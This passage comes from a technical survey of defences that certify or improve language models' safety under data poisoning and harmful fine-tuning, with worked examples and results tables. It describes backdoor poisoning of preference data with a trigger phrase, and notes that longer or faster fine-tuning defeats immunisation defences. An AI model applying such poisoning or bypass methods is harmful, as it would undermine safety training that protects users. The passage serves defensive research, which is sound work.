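- Update the interval with step size η: θ_L becomes θ_L − ηg_U, and θ_U becomes θ_U − ηg_L.

After the last batch, the intervals form a box Θ that contains every model the attacker could have produced. Therefore

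max over allowed P of H(A(P)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of H(θ).

The right-hand side no longer involves the training data. We bound it by passing intervals through the network again, this time with the test inputs. For a classifier, the proof succeeds on an input if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

An attacker who can substitute any example could produce gradients of any size. To cover this case, the provider has to clip each gradient entry to between −κ and κ during training, so that a substituted example contributes at most κ to each entry. Training with the interval calculations typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

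The proof in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the starting parameters, the settings and the order of the examples all stay the same. The last assumption is awkward for fine-tuning services because, if the provider sorts each file in a standard way, as suggested earlier, one new example can shift every later one. The provider could instead use the transport plan to pair each uploaded example with a reference example, and give it its partner's place in the order.

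### How fast the intervals widen

A toy case shows why the intervals can become too wide to use. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², and the data are ten zeros, one of which may move by up to 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses all ten examples in every step, with η = 0.1. The average of the data stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and so does θ, however long we train.

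By symmetry, the tracked interval has the form [−u, u]. The average gradient is θ minus the average of the data, so it lies between −u − 0.1 and u + 0.1. The update changes the upper end to u + 0.1(u + 0.1), or 1.1u + 0.01. After 10 steps the interval reaches 0.16, and after 50 steps it reaches 11.6, more than 100 times the true limit. The interval is too wide because the method combines the highest value of θ with the gradient for the lowest value. In an actual training run, the gradient at a high θ lowers it.

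Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness on 128 points in the plane, using a classifier with 10 parameters, 14 optimiser steps and an attacker who could flip one label. The widths of the 10 intervals added up to 339.7. Encoding the whole run as one optimisation problem and solving it exactly reduced the total to 15.3, but took 54 minutes instead of 2 seconds. Solving each step exactly but separately gave 198.5, so more than half of the excess width came from ignoring how one step depends on another.

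The intervals also grow faster in wider or deeper networks and at higher learning rates. Larger batches slow this growth because the n changed examples make up a smaller share of each batch. The experiments therefore used large batches and few passes through the data.

| Task | Examples in the dataset | What they trained | Passes | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | a network with 50 hidden units | 1 | up to 10,000 |
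| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | a linear classifier on 32 features | 3 | 60,000 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | the last layers of a small image network | 2 | 6,000 |
| Steering angles from video | 31,573 | the last layers of an image network | 2 | 10,000 |
| Film reviews | 40,000 | a network with 100 hidden units | 3 | all |

The experiment on retinal scans is the closest one here to the fine-tuning problem. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a model on images that excluded one disease, then fine-tuned it on batches in which half of the 6,000 images showed that disease. They could prove that the fine-tuned model would still be more accurate than the original if fewer than about 600 images per batch were mislabelled.

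The film review classifier is the closest to a language model. It has about 77,000 trainable parameters and takes its inputs from a frozen GPT-2. Tracking GPT-2's own parameters would be much harder, because interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth and are loose for the loss that language models use. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 90% and every token's score is uncertain by 1 in either direction. The probability could then be anywhere from 55% to 98.5%. With an uncertainty of 3, the range is 2% to 99.97%, which barely constrains the gradient.

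The number of parameters is a further obstacle. If each of 20 million LoRA parameters can differ from its reference value by up to w, the far corner of the box is about 4,470w from the reference model. In the earlier invented example, where L = 2 and the margin was 4 percentage points, the parameters could move a total distance of 0.02, which would limit w to about 0.0000045. But if the change in data could reverse the sign of a parameter's gradient, the first Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0001 could already shift that parameter by 0.0002.

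### How much of the transport ball this covers

If n of the N examples move by at most ε each and the rest stay fixed, the new file is within a W1 distance of nε/N of the original, by the conversion given earlier. But a file within that distance may have more than n examples that moved, or some that moved by more than ε. For a file of 10,000 examples, a certificate for n = 100 and ε = 1 covers only files within a W1 distance of 0.01, and it does not cover the files within that distance in which one example moves by 100 or every example moves by 0.01.

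To cover every file of 10,000 examples in that ball, the provider would have to set n = 10,000 and ε = 100. The proof would then also have to cover files in which every example moves by 100. These files can be at a W1 distance of up to 100, which is 10,000 times the radius the provider wanted.

Abstract Gradient Training fits a W∞ ball much better. If n = N, the allowed files are exactly those in which no example moves by more than ε. Sosnin and colleagues got informative bounds of this kind for the electricity data, even when all 10,000 examples in a batch could move.

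The method is also too conservative when n is small, because it allows for n changes in every batch. Suppose a file of 10,000 examples is split into 100 batches and n = 10. The intervals allow for up to 1,000 changes, but the certificate holds for only 10 in the whole file, because 11 changes could all fall in the same batch.

### Training on shards and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate shards and trains one model on each, instead of tracking parameters. For each input, the class predicted by the most models becomes the output. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a shard based only on that example's content. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes only one shard.

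In the worst case, a changed shard switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore safe against r changes if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2r + 1.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of the answer to "How do I forge a prescription?" Thirteen vote for "I", which begins a refusal, five for "Sure" and two for "You". After three changes the count could be 10 to 8, and "I" would still win. A fourth change could make it 9 to 9, so the certificate is 3, or 4 if the rule for ties favours "I". Rewriting an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different shard, so a certificate of 3 covers only one rewritten example.

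The proof makes no assumption about what happens inside a changed shard. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, a smooth loss or a particular optimiser, so it applies to transformers trained with Adam as easily as to small networks. But training on each shard must be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the seed.

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of shards. More shards raise this limit but leave each model with less data, as the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) show. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which the vote was still certified and correct for half the test images.

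| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, 509 changes are 0.85% of the 60,000 training images. On the harder task, nine changes are 0.018% of 50,000. Adding shards there made the certificate worse. Sosnin and colleagues compared voting with Abstract Gradient Training on MNIST with flipped labels and found no setting where Abstract Gradient Training gave the stronger guarantee. But voting required 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while Abstract Gradient Training took seconds.

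Much better methods of this kind may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least m clean examples to make accurate predictions, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/m poisoned examples in a file of N. If so, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided each shard model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

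Under this conjecture, the tolerance grows in proportion to the size of the file. With shards of 100 examples, a certificate can cover up to about 50 changes in a file of 10,000 examples, and up to about 500 in a file of 100,000. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, the number of poisoned examples that broke a single model hardly changed with the size of the file. Voting would therefore be most useful for providers with large files.

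### Which transport balls a vote certifies

Counting changed examples corresponds to total variation, the W1 distance under the discrete metric. A certificate for r rewritten examples covers every file of N examples within a total variation distance of r/N.

The vote also certifies a whole W1 (Wasserstein) ball under any ground metric that puts different examples at least some minimum distance apart. Under edit distance, that minimum is one word. In a ball of radius r/N, the moves add up to at most r words, so at most r examples can have changed. This radius is tiny. For 100 rewritten examples in a file of 50,000, it is 0.002 words per example.

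Embedding distances have no useful minimum, because a small change in wording can produce an almost identical embedding. Even a very small ball contains files in which every example has changed slightly. Those changes affect every shard, so the vote provides no guarantee.

### Stability and validity of generated text

A language model chooses tokens one at a time, and each choice affects the next. If poisoned data change the third token, the shard models have a different text as input when they choose the fourth, so their original votes on it no longer apply. Voting on the whole answer at once avoids this problem, but there are far too many possible answers, and models that agree on the substance will often word it differently.

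*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) solves this by having the models vote on one token at a time. Every model then continues from the winning token, even if it voted for another. The certificate for an opening passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. If the first four tokens have certificates of 9, 7, 3 and 6 changes, the first two tokens together are safe against 7 changes and all four are safe against 3.

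A certificate can guarantee stability or validity. Stability means the text stays exactly the same. Validity means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text, although other changes are possible. For example, an answer about cleaning a kitchen can safely begin with "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Changing the first word would violate stability, but only the dangerous advice would violate validity.

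Validity often has a larger certificate because the attacker has to beat every other option, not just the leader. Suppose that 20 models cast nine votes for "I", six for "You", five for "That" and none for "Sure". Two changed votes are enough to make "You" win by 8 to 7, so stability holds for only one change. Four changed votes are not enough to make "Sure" win, because "Sure" would have 4 and the other three words would share 16, so at least one of them would have 6 or more. With five changed votes, each word could have 5, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the winner. The validity certificate is therefore at least 4.

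Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, does this calculation for any set of votes. It assumes the attacker always takes votes from the leading option and gives them to the target. Once two options are tied for the lead, the attacker takes votes from both equally, then from three, and so on until the target wins.

Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker also tried voting on phrases of five tokens. When certifying validity, this took a fifth of the work and gave certificates similar to those from voting on every token. Later phrases had stronger certificates than early ones because the models tended to converge on the same stock refusal. Longer phrases reduce the delay further, but small differences in wording then split the vote.

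### Results for tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker first tested their method on an assistant that must choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and used LoRA to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. They counted an attack as successful if it replaced the chosen call with a different valid one.

The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training data, compared with a maximum of 250. For a typical request, therefore, nearly all 500 models voted for the same call. Ghitu and Wicker count insertions and deletions separately, so rewriting an example counts as two changes. A certificate of 249 changes therefore covers 124 rewritten examples, or about 0.25% of the training data.

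The vote chose the correct tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate protects the result of the vote even when that result is wrong, so some of the protected calls were wrong. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

Answering took 150 seconds when one graphics card ran the models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the vote about six times as fast, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

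### Results for preference training

The second test is closer to safety training. Ghitu and Wicker used HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful one. They split it into 20 shards and trained three small models (OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B) by preference optimisation. For validity, they used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answer as the harmful target.

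The table shows the share of prompts whose first token was certified and the average number of tokens the certificate covered, for budgets of 1 and 9 changes. In the run-off version, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Guarantee | OLMo, 1 | OLMo, 9 | Gemma, 1 | Gemma, 9 | Qwen, 1 | Qwen, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, simple vote | 94.6% | 45.5% | 86.3% | 9.6% | 91.8% | 22.5% |
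| First token stable, run-off | 100% | 62.0% | 100% | 42.4% | 100% | 53.9% |
| First token valid | 100% | 54.8% | 100% | 26.2% | 100% | 38.6% |
| Tokens stable, simple vote | 6.1 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Tokens stable, run-off | 8.1 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Tokens valid | 20.8 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

In the simple vote, a budget of 9 requires a lead of at least 19 votes, so all 20 models must agree. The figures 45.5%, 9.6% and 22.5% are therefore the shares of prompts on which every model chose the same first token.

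These budgets are a tiny share of the data. Ghitu and Wicker do not say how many comparisons they used, but the public training set has about 161,000, so one comparison is 0.0006% of it and nine are 0.006%. Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 poisoned examples for most of their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 20 shards can certify at most about 10 changes. A provider would need more than 200 shards to cover 50 rewritten examples.

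These results do not yet bound the unsafe rate. If a whole answer is stable, a deterministic judge will rate it as before. But the stable passage averaged at most about eight tokens, while the answers scored in safety tests are often several hundred tokens long. Validity rules out only one specified answer, but a harmful answer can take many forms.

Certifying each test prompt separately gives a valid but pessimistic bound on H, because it allows different changes for each prompt, whereas the attacker has to choose one set of changes for all of them. Ghitu and Wicker therefore computed a joint certificate for batches of 100 prompts. With nine changes, it raised the share of valid first tokens to between 92.6% and 99.0%. These figures need checking, because the printed formula allows the attacker to use only models that already vote for the target, and according to the proof those are the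 models the attacker cannot use. If the program followed the printed formula, the figures are too high.

### Attacks on the ensemble

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the models directly by altering about 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the target came up than with a model trained on clean data.

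The vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 48.9% for single models and was at most 5.7% for the vote. Both maximums occurred in the attack on OLMo with Tesla as the target.

No certificate explains this, because changing 10% of the data would affect every shard. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total number of optimiser steps equal, so the single model took 5,000 steps and each shard model took 250. Each shard model saw about a twentieth as many poisoned examples as a result. Comparing the shard models' vote with a single model trained for 250 steps would show how much of the effect is due to voting.

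### What a provider gives up

A provider that uses voting has to store and run many models instead of one. With LoRA, the models can share their original weights, so the provider mainly needs more computing time. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the customer receives a service rather than a single set of weights.

Splitting the data could help or harm safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA fine-tuning damaged safety much less with 100 harmless examples than with 5,000, so small shards might preserve refusals better than one long run. But if the reference data weaken refusals in most of the shard models, the vote will be unsafe too, and the certificate will only guarantee that it stays unsafe when a few examples change.

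Voting has an advantage with backdoors because the provider can compute a certificate for each prompt as it arrives, including one with a trigger that no safety test contained. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, the poisoned examples cannot have changed it. Sosnin and colleagues point out that Abstract Gradient Training can cover a whole range of possible triggers in advance, although for their retinal model even tiny triggers greatly reduced the accuracy they could prove.

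A vote's main limitation for a transport ball is that it counts an example with one changed comma as a completely new example. If a customer rewords every example slightly, every shard changes and the certificate no longer applies. The paraphrases in the subliminal learning experiments are changes of this kind.

### Combining the two methods

Sosnin and colleagues suggest that the two methods could work together, and a short calculation shows how this would cover a W1 ball. Suppose Abstract Gradient Training proves that a shard model keeps its vote if none of its examples moves by more than ε. Suppose also that the overall result stays safe even if any r shards change their votes. The provider again uses the transport plan to pair the examples, and puts each uploaded example in its partner's shard.

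In a W1 ball of radius rε/N, the moves add up to at most rε, so fewer than r examples can move by more than ε, and these can affect fewer than r shards. The other shards contain only moves of at most ε, so their votes don't change, and the result is safe for every file of N examples in the ball. With 50,000 examples and r = 249, the radius is about 0.005ε.

This certificate would cover both a light rewording of the whole file and a large change to a few examples. But it needs an interval proof for each shard model, and no such proof exists for a language model. Sharding would make the proof easier because each model trains on little data for few steps. A provider could also reduce the number of tracked parameters by training only the last layer, although in the tool-calling test, training only the last three layers already lowered both accuracy and the certificate.

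## Training for robustness to shifted data

Other researchers train a single ordinary language model, or select its data, so that shifts do less damage. Their methods don't track intervals or take votes, and they work on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Several use Wasserstein balls or transport distances. The methods don't certify that a model retains its safety behaviour, but a provider could use them to prepare a safer starting model or a cleaner dataset.

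### Wasserstein direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It compares the model's probabilities p_θ with those of a frozen reference model, p_ref, and computes the margin

m = β [ log(p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)) ],

where β is now a scale factor. The loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the model shifts towards the preferred answer.

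People's preferences vary, so the comparisons used to train a model may not represent its eventual users. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), which minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the preference data.

Their theorem concerns how well a sample of n comparisons identifies the best robust model. It assumes that the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed list of d features with length at most 1, and θ has length at most B. It also assumes that, for every dataset in the ball, the features of the two answers differ in every direction, with a mean square of at least v. This limits the radius, because the ball must not contain a dataset in which the two answers always have the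 same features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust optimum for the sample, θ̂, and the robust optimum for the source, θ*, then satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (K / (γv)) √(8 log(2/δ) / n),

where K = log(1 + e^(4βB)) and γ = β² e^(4βB) / (1 + e^(4βB))².

The constants can be large. For β = 0.1, B = 10 and d = 10, v can be at most 0.4. With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound on the distance between the two models is about 56, although no two allowed models are more than 20 apart. Bringing the bound below 20 takes about 600,000 comparisons.

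Xu and colleagues train real models by replacing the inner maximum with a gradient penalty, the first-order approximation that Bai and colleagues used for image classifiers. For a W2 ball whose radius shrinks as 1/√n, this approximation has an error of order 1/n, with no stated constant. The theorem covers only the exact robust problem for log-linear models, so it does not apply to the language models that Xu and colleagues trained with the penalty.

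The first experiment trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO's results got worse as the shift grew, while WDPO's stayed stable and were consistently better under the shift. With Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 0.55 to 0.62, but lowered the mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06. A variant with a Kullback–Leibler ball reached 0.74 on IFEval and 0.19 in mathematics, even though that ball contains only reweightings of the original comparisons. The gains on such tests may therefore have little to do with covering new data.

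### Faster rates and separate kinds of shift

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, point out a gap in the proof for WDPO. The proof shows that the sample loss is close to the true loss for any model chosen in advance, but applies this result to a model chosen using the same sample. In their own analysis, they fill the gap by covering all allowed models at once, which makes the dependence on the number of features explicit.

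Their method is a robust version of REBEL, an algorithm that replaces the comparisons with a regression. In each round, the current model p_t writes two answers to every prompt, and a reward model gives them scores r₁ and r₂. The loss is

( (1/η) [ log(p_θ(y₁|x) / p_t(y₁|x)) − log(p_θ(y₂|x) / p_t(y₂|x)) ] − (r₁ − r₂) )²,

where η controls how far the model moves in one round. The robust version minimises the worst average of this loss over a ball, and centres the ball on newly written answers each round.

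The squared loss improves the error bound because its curvature does not shrink at large margins. In the bound for WDPO, the curvature γ shrinks exponentially as βB grows, whereas robust REBEL's corresponding constant does not depend on B. Sahu and Wells prove that, for linear rewards and log-linear models, robust REBEL's squared parameter error falls as √(d/n), and as d/n under further technical conditions. At the faster rate, halving the parameter error takes 4 times as much data instead of 16. They obtain the faster rate for WDPO too.

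In practice, the Wasserstein version of robust REBEL again uses a gradient penalty. Sahu and Wells report that their methods outperformed earlier robust and non-robust ones on the emotion task, on mixtures of reward objectives, and on a separate helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

A single ball treats all shifts alike. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, instead set separate radii for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the preference labels. They can solve the label part exactly. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), which is higher by exactly m. If an opponent may flip a share r of the labels, the worst-case loss is therefore

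log(1 + e^(−m)) + r · max(m, 0).

A larger margin always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − r)/r), which is 4.6 for r = 1% and 2.9 for r = 5%, so training does not push the model to complete confidence in any label.

The prompt part is only approximate. Jian and Yang use gradient ascent to search for harmful changes to each prompt's embedding, with a fixed penalty and a limit on how far each prompt can move. The search gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, and the limit rules out shifts in which a few prompts move a long way. Under assumptions similar to those for WDPO, they prove that the parameter error falls roughly as the inverse fourth root of the size of the smallest group.

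In tests on emotion data with all three kinds of shift at once, Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with TPO identified the preferred answer in 85.3% of comparisons, against 84.2% with WDPO and 82.6% with DPO. In the worst-served group, the figures were 79.9%, 78.8% and 76.4%. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, WDPO's average accuracy was lower than DPO's in every test environment, including 86.7% against 87.4% under the combined shift.

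### Robust regret

Training for the worst case can also make a model needlessly cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so optimizing its scores too far can make the answers worse even as the scores keep rising. Here the ball surrounds the learned rewards, and an opponent may change the rewards of the possible answers to a prompt by a total of up to δ.

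Suppose that the model gives answer i with probability π_i, and that its learned reward is r_i. Ordinary robust optimisation assumes that the opponent lowers the reward of the most probable answer, so it maximises

Σ π_i r_i − δ · max_i π_i.

The regret version compares the model with the best policy for the changed rewards, and minimises the largest possible gap. This amounts to maximising

Σ π_i r_i − max_i (r_i − δπ_i).

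When three answers have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 2, ordinary robust optimisation gives each answer a probability of one third, for an average reward of 0.6. The regret version gives them probabilities of 53%, 43% and 3%, for an average of 0.88. If the third answer is harmful, ordinary robust optimisation, the more pessimistic method, would produce it ten times as often.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true and learned rewards rank the answers in the same order, the regret solution earns at least as much true reward as the ordinary robust solution. The exact solutions assume that training can freely set the probability of every answer. For a language model, Wang and colleagues estimate the regret term from a few sampled answers, smooth the maximum and rescale the probabilities, which would otherwise be tiny.

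Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained with one reward model and evaluated with a larger one that was not used in training. The table shows the highest improvement each method reached, as scored by the larger model and averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret version | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.27 |
| PPO, a standard method | 1.20 |
| Ordinary robust optimisation | 0.79 |

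The ordinary robust method did worse than both methods with no robustness term. But to stop training at the peak, a developer needs a second reward model better than the one used for training.

### Why robust alignment does not certify retention

In all four methods, the ball surrounds data or rewards used during alignment, before any customer fine-tunes the model. Suppose one could prove that an aligned model θ0 has an average DPO loss of at most 0.1 on every preference dataset in the ball. A comparison the model gets wrong has a margin of zero or less, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The model could therefore get at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the comparisons in any such dataset wrong.

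This guarantee covers only the choice between two given answers, so the model could still write a harmful third one. It also applies only to θ0. Once a customer fine-tunes on P, the provider needs a bound on H(A(P)), but the robust objective doesn't limit how far A moves the parameters or how much the unsafe rate changes as a result.

Robust alignment might still produce a better starting model. To find out, a provider could align one copy with DPO and another with WDPO, fine-tune both on the same customer data, and compare their unsafe rates. The published experiments mostly measure preferences, rewards and general ability. The closest is a poisoning test by Jian and Yang, who flipped some training labels and tested on clean comparisons. TPO did best at high poisoning rates when the attacker targeted the clearest comparisons, while a method designed for random errors did best when the flips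 were random. However, they poisoned the data used for alignment, not later fine-tuning, and measured preference accuracy.

### Moving a dataset towards a safe reference

Safety Optimal Transport, the method in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, works on the customer's data instead. It gives every uploaded example a weight, and chooses the weights w to minimise

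(1 − a) · OT(P_w, Q) − a · OT(P_w, M).

Here P_w is the weighted upload, Q is a set of 50 trusted examples from the same task, M is a set of 5,000 harmful examples, and OT is the transport cost. The objective favours weights that bring P_w closer to Q and further from M, and the main experiments weight these two aims equally (a = 0.5). The ground metric is the cosine distance between the examples' last-token vectors in the final layer of a frozen, safety-aligned model. After computing the weights with Sinkhorn's algorithm and gradient descent, the method keeps the 80% of examples with the largest weights and fine-tunes on them with LoRA.

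In the main tests, the uploads had 5,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. The table gives the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning, as judged by a language model. Lower scores are safer. DSIR is an earlier method that selects examples resembling a target dataset.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: no selection | DSIR | Safety Optimal Transport | Qwen3-8B: no selection | DSIR | Safety Optimal Transport |
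|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (SlimOrca) | 0.426 | 0.235 | 0.197 | 0.649 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 0.291 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.626 | 0.300 | 0.239 |
| Mathematics (MetaMathQA) | 0.371 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.670 | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.403 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.665 | 0.242 | 0.231 |

Safety Optimal Transport had the lowest score in every row, though its lead over DSIR was sometimes tiny. Usefulness changed little; for example, Llama's accuracy on news topics fell from 87.6% to 85.9%.

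Further tests with Llama on SlimOrca suggest that most of the benefit comes from the trusted examples. The score was 0.224 with the pull alone and 0.441 with the push alone, the latter slightly worse than with no selection. Replacing the 50 task examples with general safe examples raised the score to 0.543. But the choice of harmful data hardly mattered, since a different harmful set gave 0.194.

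Dropping examples also matters more than reweighting them. Selection without weighted training gave 0.205, compared with 0.377 for weighted training without selection. As printed, the formula for the training weights exponentiates numbers that sum to at most 1 across 4,000 examples, so most of the weights must be nearly equal.

The method uses the transport cost to choose data, and minimising that cost doesn't bound the unsafe rate of a model trained on that data. The optimisation may also fail to find the best weights, because the push makes the objective non-convex. The method could still complement a certificate. A provider could use its own reference data as Q, filter an upload that lies outside the transport ball, and measure the distance again. If the filtered file falls inside the ball, the certificate applies to the model trained on it, regardless of what the filter removed or missed.

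### Simulating harmful fine-tuning during alignment

Some defences prepare the starting model by simulating an attack on it. Booster, for example, takes a small step that would make the model better at producing harmful answers, and trains the model so that this step achieves little. If L_H is the loss on a set of harmful examples and g is its gradient, Booster adds a multiple of

L_H(θ) − L_H(θ − εg/‖g‖)

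to the safety loss. For small ε, no other step of length ε lowers the harmful loss much more, so the formula approximates an inner maximum over changes in the parameters.

An exact maximum of this kind could support a certificate. If H(θ) stayed below τ for all parameters within ε of θ0, any fine-tuning data that moved the model by at most ε would be safe. Booster's single step only estimates the maximum for small ε, and it measures the fall in harmful training loss rather than the rise in the unsafe rate.

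Another defence, Vaccine, simulates damage to the model's internal activations by shifting the output of each attention layer in the direction that most increases the safety loss. It then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two defences in Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful examples.

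| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |

The combined defence produced the mildest content but the fewest refusals. But the test had only ten prompts, so the refusal rates of 50% and 20% represent five and two refusals. In a second run with the same settings, the model with the combined defence refused four times. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. They also did not test an undefended model, so the experiment cannot show how much protection any of the defences gave.

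*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a related defence called BECON. BECON uses a term similar to Booster's, giving more weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most. It also tries to make the curvature of the harmful loss much greater in some directions than in others, which can slow gradient descent. In a test with Llama-2-7B, the first part alone lowered the unsafe rate from 23.9% to 10.4%, the second alone to 20.1%, and both together to 3.7%.

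Their theorem gives a lower bound on how far the harmful loss stays above its minimum after a given number of steps. The bound is higher when the curvature is more uneven and when the gradients along the attacker's run are smaller. But the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and gradient descent on the whole dataset. The bound also depends on gradients along the attacker's run, which nobody knows before the attack. BECON reduces only the gradients near the starting model, and gradients can change substantially later in a run, as the argument about bending training paths showed.

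The main experiment varied the share of harmful examples in a file of 1,000 school mathematics problems. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds. The defence Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data during fine-tuning and applies a proximal penalty.

| Defence | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
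| Vaccine | 1.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Lisa | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| BECON | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 15.6% with BECON, 11.3% with no defence and 9.4% with Lisa.

If the clean file is P0, each row gives the unsafe rate along one line from the centre of the transport ball, because the W1 distance grows in proportion to the harmful share. With a tolerance of 5%, the undefended model already fails at a harmful share of 5%, while BECON passes at 20% and fails at 25%. If D is the distance between the mathematics problems and the harmful examples, a valid certificate for these procedures must have a radius below 0.05D without a defence and below 0.25D with BECON. These upper limits follow from the failures and are subject to the uncertainty in the measured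 rates. A pass does not rule out failure on other files at the same distance.

One reason for caution is that the harmful examples used for immunisation, attack and testing all came from the same collection, BeaverTails, although they did not overlap. Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken if an attacker's data contain substantially different kinds of harm. Changing the harmful reference made little difference to Safety Optimal Transport, but that method also had trusted examples from the customer's task, which a defence applied before release would not have.

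Fine-tuning for longer or at a higher learning rate also overcomes the protection. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the immunised Llama model on harmful examples alone, a short run left its unsafe rate at 1.0%. A run four times as long raised the rate to 27.5%, and one twenty times as long raised it to 52.5%. The short run with five times the learning rate gave 34.3%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. That may be enough for a fine-tuning service, which sets the learning rate and the number of steps, but not for a model with open weights.

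## Guarantees that hold for any fine-tuning data

A provider can get guarantees that hold for any customer data by limiting how far training moves the parameters, keeping safety examples in the training mix, or checking every answer against a separate, fixed model. These methods need no ground metric or radius, so a Wasserstein certificate is worth using only if it guarantees more safety or allows more useful training.

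### Limiting how far the parameters move

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, measure safety by a gap, written Γ(θ) here. It is the model's average loss on ideal answers to safety prompts, minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve. Let L_s be the Lipschitz constant of this loss within a distance ε of the starting model θ0. Then every θ in that region satisfies

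Γ(θ) ≤ Γ(θ0) + L_s ε.

The theorem is stated for the model that training finds, but its proof works for every model in the region, including one trained on openly harmful data. The proof also holds if the training path bends, because L_s covers every direction at every point.

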